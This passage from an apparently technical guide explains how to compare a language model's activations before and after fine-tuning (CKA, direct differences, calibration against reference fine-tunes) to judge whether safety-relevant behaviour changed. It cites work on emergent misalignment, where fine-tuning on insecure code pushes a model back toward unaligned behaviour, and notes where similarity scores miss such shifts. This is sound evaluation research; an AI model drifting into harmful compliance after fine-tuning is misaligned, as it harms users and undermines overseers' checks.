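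Subtracting one version's activations from the other's also reveals a change that CKA, CCA and the usual Procrustes distance miss. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to the activations of every prompt, centring removes it, and all three indices indicate a perfect match. The offset may still affect the model's behaviour, because the later layers may not have compensated for it. Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations is an established way of steering its behaviour.

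*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) used average shifts of this kind to study emergent misalignment. It compared the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the Instruct version, and the Instruct version after fine-tuning on insecure code. It used the average difference between the Instruct and base activations as an "alignment direction". The insecure-code model resembled the Instruct model along this direction in the early layers, but moved back towards the base model in the deeper ones. CKA could have shown that the three versions differed, but not that one had moved back towards another. Projecting activations from a harmless fine-tune onto the same direction would show how much of this movement was specific to insecure code.

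For each prompt, Zhu and colleagues measured the shift along their safety direction S, a unit vector, as (yᵢ − xᵢ) · S. Among prompts whose harmfulness score changed, the rank correlation between this shift and the change in score was 0.48 for the 3B model and 0.28 for the 7B model. These correlations are modest and exclude the prompts whose score stayed the same, about two thirds of the total. But the measure gives a separate value for each prompt, which CKA does not.

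Direct comparison has the opposite weakness to CKA, because a rotation produces large differences even if the later layers undo it. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) therefore combines linear CKA with the cosine similarity between the two versions' centred activations for each prompt. A pure rotation lowers the cosine similarity but leaves CKA at 1. Another check is to fit the rotation that best aligns the two versions. If this removes most of the difference between them, the arrangement of the prompts' activations has hardly changed.

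### A procedure for comparing two versions

The following order keeps the choice of method from depending on the results.

1. **State the claim.** "Fine-tuning changed the middle layers more on harmful requests than on harmless ones" is a claim about representations, which an index can help test. "The new version is as safe as the old one" is a claim about behaviour, so the main evidence has to come from outputs. Writing the claim down first also prevents a high score from turning into a claim of safety afterwards.

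2. **Choose the prompts, layers and token positions.** Use separate sets of prompts for the behaviour of concern and for ordinary use, and score them separately to avoid dilution. Give both versions exactly the same text, including any chat formatting. Compute every layer, because picking the most striking one afterwards exaggerates the result. The last token of the prompt is a sensible position for studying refusals, since the model is about to begin its answer there. For behaviour that develops later in an answer, feed both versions the same written answer and compare the activations on its tokens. Giordani used the first 64 tokens of each answer.

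3. **Set the number of inputs.** Too few inputs push standard CKA towards 1 and can hide a change, so use the debiased estimator and calculate the effective dimension. Rare behaviour sets a second minimum. If it affects a fraction q of prompts, about 3/q randomly chosen prompts give a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt. For q = 1%, that is 300 prompts, but a single affected prompt will barely change an average. Collecting relevant prompts deliberately is usually better than enlarging a random sample.

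4. **Check for outliers.** Versions of one model often share the same massive activations, so recompute the score without the first token of each text and without the largest rows. Report both scores if they differ.

5. **Use two indices with different invariances.** Debiased CKA and a direct comparison of the activations are a good pair. If CKA is high but the direct differences are large, look for a rotation, a change of scale or a shift common to all prompts. If both suggest little change, a weak direction may still have changed, because both give most weight to strong directions. A probe trained on the old version and applied unchanged to the new one can test a particular direction. CKA and centred Procrustes distance are a less useful pair for this purpose, since both ignore rotations and common shifts.

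6. **Calibrate against changes of known size.** Fine-tune the original model on harmless data, with the same method and a similar number of steps, and compute the same scores. Then do the same with models whose behaviour has changed by a known amount, for example by training on 1%, 10% and 100% harmful examples. The harmless models show what ordinary change looks like, and the others show whether the index would have detected the problem. With m harmless models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19. A handful is still better than none: Bao and colleagues found that four to eight reference models of each kind gave nearly the same results as sixteen.

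7. **Measure behaviour separately.** Run both versions on the same behavioural tests and report the results by category, because an average can hide a change here too. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, did this for 213 publicly available fine-tuned models. They used 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance, and subtracted the original model's average in each category. Small tests miss small changes. With 300 prompts and a harmful-answer rate of about 10%, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points if their answers are independent. The probability of opening with a refusal can reveal a shift before it changes which answer the model gives.

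8. **Report everything needed to repeat and interpret the comparison.** Include results that showed no change, since a reader can't otherwise tell how many layers, prompts or indices the researchers tried.

For step 8, a report should contain:

- the exact revision of each model, the fine-tuning method, and the amount of further training;
- the prompts, their number and source, the chat format, and the layers and token positions;
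- the formula and estimator for each index, and any centring, standardising or removal of units;
- scores with and without outlying inputs, for every layer and each set of prompts;
- scores for the reference models, and for an unrelated model if the claim concerns lineage;
- the behavioural results, with their uncertainty, for the same versions.

Exact revisions matter because developers can replace a public model's files without changing its name. Zeng and colleagues could name the public source of all 34 models they tested but had not recorded which revisions they downloaded.

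Many users can't afford to train reference models. They can compare the new version with other published fine-tunes of the same original, but these will differ in training method and training duration as well as in behaviour. Without references, it is safer to describe a score as a measurement on particular prompts than to call it large or small.

### What a high or a low score permits

Suppose a new version has a CKA of 0.98 with the old one on a set of test prompts, and harmless fine-tunes score between 0.97 and 0.99. Unless outliers are inflating the score, the two versions arrange these prompts in nearly the same way along their highest-variance directions, and the difference is within the range of ordinary fine-tuning. If unrelated models score far lower on the same prompts, the result also supports a shared origin. It doesn't justify skipping a safety evaluation, and it doesn't show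 that the two versions represent other prompts similarly.

A score of 0.80 against the same references would mean that training had changed how the model represents these prompts more than harmless fine-tuning usually does. That is a good reason to examine the affected layers and prompts, but the change could be harmless or even intended. In Zhu and colleagues' 7B model, CKA on harmless requests fell to 0.62 at layer 24, while accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 33% to 36%.

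A low CKA score can also reflect a change in answer format. The original Qwen models never began an answer with a marked section of reasoning, but after fine-tuning, the 7B model did so for 60% of the harmful requests. Activations at the last token of a prompt help determine how the answer begins, so this change in format alone could lower CKA considerably. Feeding both versions the same written answer, with and without the reasoning section, would help separate the change in format from a change in how the model handles the request.
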